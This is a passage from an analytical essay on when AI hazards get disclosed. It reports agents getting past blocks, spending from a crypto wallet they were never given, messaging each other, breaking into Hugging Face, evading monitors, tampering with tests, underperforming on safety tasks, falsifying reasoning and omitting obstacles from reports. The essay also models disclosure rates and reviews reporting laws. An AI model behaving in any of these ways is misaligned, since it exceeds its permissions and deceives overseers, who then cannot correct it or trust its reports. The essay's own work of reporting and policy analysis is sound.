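OpenAI has since put many such cases on a public web page. By 16 October the page listed 19, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it. OpenAI discovered the payment only in September.

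Companies and outsiders can also disagree about what needs reporting. OpenAI said that its agents' activity on several American government websites did not amount to breaches, according to Mother Jones. In another case, a press report revealed an incident involving a wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that it had considered the episode similar to examples it had already published, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting behaviour that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident.

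### The emails at OpenAI

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 29 September 2026) revealed that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attacks because they worried that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures.

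In the full article, which the Indian newspaper DT Next also carried, two employees said that staff had for months raised concerns about testing and had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage safety from day to day. They said managers brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly. Outside researchers had similar complaints about OpenAI's ordinary computer security. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems, and OpenAI's head of information security called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

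Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety and took every security concern seriously. He said it had internal channels for reporting safety problems and had acted immediately on the flaws outside researchers raised. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. His published reply does not address what the executives wrote back to the two employees.

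One reason for caution about this story is that the reporters quoted little from the messages they saw, so outsiders can't tell how specific the warnings were or exactly when the employees sent them. Another is that employees at any large company complain about security, and a reporter looking back after an attack will pick out the complaints that turned out to be right. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

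But OpenAI's later statements support the two employees on the main point. According to Tom's Hardware, the company's technical report in August found that the agents had been leaving each other messages since May, two months before the attack. Forlini also quotes OpenAI as saying it had extended its monitoring for misalignment (behaviour that the developers did not authorise and would not have wanted) to all training and evaluation traffic, so the monitoring had not covered all of that traffic before.

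By the test used for older cases, OpenAI had its evidence once a competent employee understood the problem, which was no later than the date of the emails. The closest parallel is Dan Applegate's memo about the DC-10, which also stayed inside the company until after the accident. The OpenAI emails became public 11 weeks after the attack and the memo about a year after the Paris crash, both too late to help the victims.

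Publication in the spring might not have prevented the attack. Outsiders would have read that two employees thought the monitoring was poor, and executives could have answered that the models had no way out of the test environment. But organisations such as Hugging Face would have had some reason to watch for OpenAI's agents.

### Warnings ahead of harm

The quickest disclosure of an incident in the table concerns a training run on 20 September, in which an OpenAI research model contacted an outside chatbot without permission. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI told the public within days and paused training of its most capable models. The Medicare breach had gone unnoticed for up to eight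 weeks, which delayed its disclosure.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set for it. This is the clearest case in the table of a warning that changed a company's plans before the product reached customers. But withholding a model removes only part of the danger, since the attack on Hugging Face also involved a model OpenAI had not released.

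Two of the other early warnings come from *system cards*, documents in which developers describe how they tested a model and what they found. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from or tamper with its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in two evaluations. The company stressed that the model could not finish these tasks without escaping. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI released the model despite these findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for its openness but thought the company had no plan to fix the monitoring problem.

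OpenAI also published a finding about the earlier GPT-6 Astra that its monitors had not flagged. Researchers gave the model matched coding tasks and described some of them as safety research. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that the model met about 10 percent of the hidden marking criteria on the "safety" tasks and about 16 percent on the matched tasks described differently. A customer would have been unlikely to discover this difference. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically and suggested that it might find such tasks suspicious.

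The remaining two warnings rest on unnamed sources. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Axios on 26 September, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm, and many were not public.

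The total depends on what counts as an incident. It includes unsuccessful attempts, and the companies had designed some of the tests to provoke misbehaviour. At the 1.5 percent rate from the Opus 5.5 tests, 20,000 incidents would take about 1.3 million runs. At the rate of real break-ins that Anthropic found (3 in 141,006), they would take about 940 million runs. So the great majority of these incidents were probably much less serious than the Hugging Face attack, although nobody outside the investigations can check this.

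The second report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, is more worrying. More than two dozen sources told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

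An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded more, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Unlike the inspectors at Zimmer, these sources gave the public no records to check. Two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one disgruntled employee, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with what they said about monitoring. But a reader cannot tell which models the sources meant, how often those models hid their reasoning, or how many employees disagreed. Sworn testimony would be much easier to weigh, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly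 Warn*.

### What lawsuits have brought out

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Inc. Russia adds that, according to his office, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations that its agents had been in their systems, and most of these cases had not been public. A month earlier OpenAI's page had listed 19 incidents, although the two counts may use different definitions. The Bulgarian article *Калифорния съди OpenAI* reports that Bonta also complained that the company had not given him the details he had asked for. OpenAI replied that it had made serious and transparent efforts to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for a difficulty every major AI laboratory had found.

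A state can sue without a grieving family as plaintiff, which removes one of the usual obstacles. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and so far his suit has mainly revealed the number of incidents.

Suits over deaths linked to chatbots follow the older pattern closely. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could make their files public. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint drew on his conversations with ChatGPT and alleged that OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

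If that allegation is right, the company's computers held evidence of danger to one boy while he was still alive. Under the "competent employee" test, it also matters whether any employee saw that evidence. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later it estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure harm that ChatGPT caused. But only OpenAI could have produced the estimate, and it did so after families had gone to court. These cases count as "after visible harm".

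OpenAI quickly volunteered one internal warning about ChatGPT. In April 2025 it released an update that flattered users excessively, even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt "off". OpenAI soon withdrew the update and wrote that releasing it had been "the wrong call", according to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, but by then the public had already been using it.

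### Whether the early warnings needed the July attack

Many of the disclosures in the table followed directly from the attack at Hugging Face. Anthropic began its review because of the attack, and OpenAI set up its disclosure page after it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September, sets out how the company will voluntarily report such behaviour. A source told Axios that the attack had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September also cited the recent hacks in his public warning, according to Fortune (2026).

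The two system cards are the main exception. Developers were already publishing such cards before July, so both would probably have appeared without the attack, perhaps with less in them. The other four warnings in the "before injury" rows depended on closer monitoring, new reporting rules or employees' alarm, all of which seem to have increased after the attack. Without it, those four would probably have come out later or not at all.

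People inside AI companies had spoken up before July, but mostly in general terms. In June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy (The Japan Times, 2024). More insiders went public or quit in February 2026, according to Axios (2026). OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its coming models could pose high cybersecurity risks. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classified that announcement as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. Like Keswani's articles about Bhopal, these warnings were predictions and gave outsiders little to act on.

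Specific secrets took longer to become public. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 that a hacker had got into its internal messaging systems, but the public found out only 15 months later, from the press. Fortune (2024) reports that the breach led an employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, to write to the board about weak security, and that OpenAI later fired him.

But some detailed evidence about agents was public before July. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had begun collecting incidents for a report covering February and March 2026. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* now lists 44 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI also says, in the statement that Engadget quotes, that it had already published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. If those publications count, the general danger became public "before visible harm", as Maltoni's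 results on vinyl chloride technically did at a conference in 1973. In both cases the evidence seems to have made little difference until something worse happened.

Whom the agents attacked also mattered. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it within days. Services Australia had shown no sign of noticing its own intrusion in the 12 weeks before OpenAI wrote to it. If the agents had attacked only organisations that failed to notice, the evidence might have stayed in OpenAI's logs, and the company would have had less reason to go back and read them.

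## What would bring an AI warning out before a catastrophe

Whether an AI warning comes out in time depends on whether disclosure or harm happens first. Nobody knows how long either would take for AI, but the arithmetic shows how much faster disclosure would have to become to make a difference.

### Two clocks

Suppose a company holds evidence of a hazard. Disclosure comes at a constant rate of *a* a year and visible harm at a constant rate of *b*. A rate of 0.05 means roughly a 5 percent chance in any one year and an average wait of 20 years. At any moment before either has happened, the odds that disclosure comes next are *a* to *b*, so

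P(disclosure first) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.2, disclosure comes first 20 percent of the time. Raising *a* to 0.2 makes it 50 percent, but reaching 80 percent would take an *a* of 0.8, 16 times the original rate. Lowering *b* also helps. If *a* stays at 0.05, halving *b* raises the chance from 20 to 33 percent.

Sometimes the harm arrives after a fixed period of *T* years, for example when a faulty part wears out. The chance that disclosure comes first is then

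1 − e^(−*aT*).

With *a* at 0.05, the chance that a warning gets out is about 10 percent over 2 years and 63 percent over 20 years. The DC-10 memo was written 20 months before the Paris crash, so at the same rate it would have had an 8 percent chance of getting out before the crash.

Somebody must also act on the disclosure. If regulators need a year to respond, the 20 percent in the first example falls to 16 percent, because the harm sometimes happens during that year.

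The weakest assumption is that the timing of disclosure is independent of the timing of harm. In the industrial cases, injuries led to the lawsuits and inquiries that made the files public, so disclosure was slow before anyone noticed the victims and much faster afterwards. A disclosure rate calculated from famous scandals would therefore be too high for the period before harm, which is the period that matters here.

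### How fast people leak secrets

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure how often people reveal a shared secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. In his model, *N* people know the secret and each has a chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The yearly rate of exposure, which corresponds to *a* above, is

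1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
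| The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes deliberately used the lowest figure, which makes a conspiracy look easier to keep secret. Even so, he calculated that a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would very probably have come out within four years.

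Secrets known to fewer people are less likely to leak. For a hazard that 1,000 employees know about, Grimes's lowest estimate gives an *a* of 0.004 and his highest gives 0.22. If *b* is again 0.2, disclosure comes first 2 percent of the time with the lowest estimate and 52 percent with the highest. This range is too wide to conclude much about a single company.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises several objections to Grimes's estimate. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes people look worse at keeping them than they are. He also counted the whole staff of each agency, which makes people look better at it. If only 300 of the National Security Agency's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the true leak rate was 100 times his estimate. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks the second outweighs the first, but nobody can check that without a list of the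 secrets people kept. His three cases are also very different; the Tuskegee researchers, for instance, had published their work in medical journals.

Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that the people who exposed these secrets had not taken part in the wrongdoing. The objection matters less for hidden hazards, because the person who reveals one may well be a worried employee who had no part in the decision.

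Grimes's mathematics also had errors, which *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) criticised. In the original version, the chance that a secret had already leaked could fall over time as the people who knew it died. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations but left the conclusions unchanged, because those conclusions assumed a constant number of people. Oddly, the yearly rate still can never exceed 1, so even a secret shared by a billion people would take three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure.

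Hagen's paper cites the philosopher David Coady's point that a secret often needs to last only until the plan it protects has worked. A company that wants to release a model on schedule may need to hide a bad test result for only a few months.

### What is different about AI

AI companies replace their models quickly. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A warning about one model may be useful for only two months, and if *a* is 0.05, the chance that it comes out in that time is less than 1 percent. But some dangers, such as poor monitoring of tests, carry over from one model to the next, so insiders have more time to warn about them. Companies that release models frequently also publish system cards frequently.

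Many more people know about AI hazards than knew about the asbestos executives' letters. Even at Grimes's highest rate, 10,000 employees who shared a secret would leak it only two or three times a year. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios for its November article about unreleased models. Even if those sources influenced one another, people at AI companies seem far more willing to talk than the people in Grimes's three cases.

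That could change, because a company can restrict its most alarming results to a small team, and fewer employees may see those results if AI systems take over more of the research. At Grimes's highest rate, cutting the number of people who know from 1,000 to 50 would lower *a* from 0.22 to 0.01.

Many AI researchers also expect to publish what they find, which was not true in most of the industrial cases. But the company usually decides what goes into the paper, as Goodrich's article on the bone disease suggests.

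Evidence of AI risk is harder to use than evidence of an industrial hazard. When Maltoni found liver cancer in rats, scientists knew what the same tumour would do to a person. A finding that a model sometimes evades its monitors is also a measurement, but several more steps separate it from a catastrophe, and experts disagree about all of them. No injured person can sue over such a finding, and an official who acts on it may look foolish if nothing happens.

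### Whether small incidents will come first

The best reason for optimism is that AI may cause small harms before large ones, and small harms get people talking. Most of the early warnings that came out after July 2026 seem to have depended on the attack on Hugging Face.

The two-clock model can include this. Let small incidents happen at a rate of *s* a year, let *b* now be the rate of catastrophes, and suppose the first small incident raises the disclosure rate from *a* to a higher rate *c*. The chance that disclosure precedes catastrophe becomes

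*a* / (*a* + *b* + *s*) + *s* / (*a* + *b* + *s*) × *c* / (*c* + *b*).

The first term covers warnings that come out unprompted, and the second covers those that come out after a small incident. Here *a* stays at 0.05, *b* stays at 0.2, and *c* is 1.

| Small incidents | Chance that disclosure comes before the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One every ten years | 38% |
| One a year | 71% |

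Frequent small incidents would thus do more good than quadrupling the ordinary rate of disclosure, which gave 50 percent.

But there are good reasons to doubt the bottom row. A small incident reveals only the hazard that caused it. The attack on Hugging Face led companies to search their logs for break-ins, but it would not have led them to disclose that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If models get better at hiding what they do, outsiders will see fewer incidents even as the danger grows, and may conclude that the models have become safer. People can also get used to near misses, as NASA did with the shuttle's seals.

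The first large harm may also be irreversible. The asbestos letters came out decades late, but they still helped victims in court and put pressure on the industry. After an AI catastrophe, there might be no survivors for a warning to help, or people might no longer be able to regain control of the system. Lawsuits and public inquiries, which exposed many industrial hazards, would then be useless.

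The industrial record is probably a better guide to AI companies' incentives than to when a warning would come out. AI companies have the same reasons as older companies to keep quiet, including sales, competition and fear of lawsuits. Their openness is mostly voluntary, so it could end when it becomes expensive. On timing, the record contains nothing quite like two dozen employees talking to one reporter. People who think the record is a poor guide to AI can also point out that the sample is biased toward famous scandals, and that AI companies warn about their own products, while asbestos firms did not publish reports on how their dust might kill people.

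### What the reporting rules cover

New laws could raise the disclosure rate before anyone is hurt. The table shows the main channels as of December 2026.

| Channel | Status | What triggers it | Who is told | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: incident reports | In force | Mostly harm, but also some deception by a model | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
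| California: summaries of risks from internal use | In force | A schedule, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| California: transparency reports | In force | Release of a new model | The public | The report, with redactions |
| California: whistleblower protection | In force | Evidence of catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law | Attorney general, federal authorities or managers | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
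| New York: incident reports | From January 2027 | As in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from 2028 |
| Illinois: independent audits | Law in force from January 2027 | A schedule, once a year | The company and state officials | A summary |
| European Union: incident reports | In force | Mostly harm, but also serious security breaches | The EU's AI Office | Usually nothing |
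| European Union: model reports | In force, under a voluntary code | Release of a new model | The EU's AI Office | A summary in some cases |
| Federal whistleblower bill | Not passed | Evidence of danger, or a breach of the law | Government or managers | Nothing required |
| Evaluators inside the companies | Promised | Evidence the evaluators find | The evaluators | Depends on their agreement with the company |

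### Incident reports

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of *frontier models*, the systems trained with the most computing power. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report within 15 days of discovery:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and death or injury results
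- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the last, which covers deception, can apply before anyone is hurt, and it excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it. A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

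The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow these definitions are. It injured nobody and did no known damage on that scale, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it counted as deception. Lawyers could argue over whether agents that passed each other messages were deceiving OpenAI, and whether that raised the risk of catastrophe. The two employees' emails about poor monitoring described no incident.

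The American chemical law is much broader, since a test on rats can be enough to require a report. A similar rule for AI would cover many laboratory test results, but it would also produce a flood of reports. Companies may still withhold evidence if they think they can defend their own reading of the rule, as the 1991 chemical amnesty showed.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But its definition of an incident, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, closely follows California's. A shorter deadline does not help with evidence that falls outside the definition. As in California, members of the public will also be able to report incidents, but they would first have to find out about them. New York's new office must publish annual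 reports starting in 2028, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines as those that harm people, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights to an outside computer. This rule comes closer than the American laws to covering the July attack. The code also asks companies to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before they release it, and to publish a summary if that is needed to reduce those risks.

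### Reports that do not wait for an incident

California's quarterly summaries may matter more than its incident reports because the summaries cover catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally, including models it has never released. An official could learn of a danger that no customer has encountered. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and it can propose a different reporting schedule. The state must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries or the incident reports through public-records requests.

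Confidentiality is useful because a detailed account of how a model hacked a company could help others do the same. But it also means that the response depends on whether officials understand the reports they receive. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that California's agencies need access to specialist expertise to assess them. Federal officials had thousands of reports about chemicals and often did little with them.

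Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. California and New York have no such requirement. Before the governor signed the law in July 2026, MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* described the auditor's task as checking whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. A company that writes an undemanding framework will find it easier to pass the audit.

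The clock model gives a rough idea of what a good audit could achieve. An annual audit with a 30 percent chance of finding and publicising a given hazard would add about 0.36 to *a*. Starting from the original rates, that would raise the chance that disclosure comes first from 20 percent to about 67 percent. An annual audit with only a 5 percent chance would raise it to about 34 percent.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and violations include skipping an audit or failing to report an incident.

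Evaluators who work inside the company could see evidence between audits. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. They would resemble the quality inspectors at the Zimmer nuclear plant, but would work for a separate employer. But they may be little more use to the public than the company's own staff if the company can end the arrangement or veto what they publish. The laboratory that studied asbestos for the industry worked under that kind of agreement.

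### Protection for employees

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that these laws leave out many AI dangers because they are not yet illegal. They also describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

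California's law protects employees who report lawful but dangerous activity only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk and their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer without those duties who came across evidence of such a danger would be protected only by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations.

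Large developers in California must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, tell the person who made a report every month what they have done about it, and share reports with their directors at least once a quarter. The two OpenAI employees' emails reached top executives anyway, so this channel would have helped mainly by creating a record and informing the board.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read those words as requiring a catastrophe. It would also cover former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*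 (2026). It does not offer rewards like those that seem to encourage reports of health-care fraud.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in November. Supporters had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December.

A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and outside verification nationwide. It would also replace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, was rewriting it after the November elections to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require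 audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes any new law uncertain.

California's new protections do not cover employees who go to reporters, although that is how the emails at OpenAI and the fears about unreleased models became public. European law can protect them. Since August 2026 it has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, including those who go to the press because they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. But they must still be reporting a breach of the law, and a company can discover that its model is dangerous without having broken the law.
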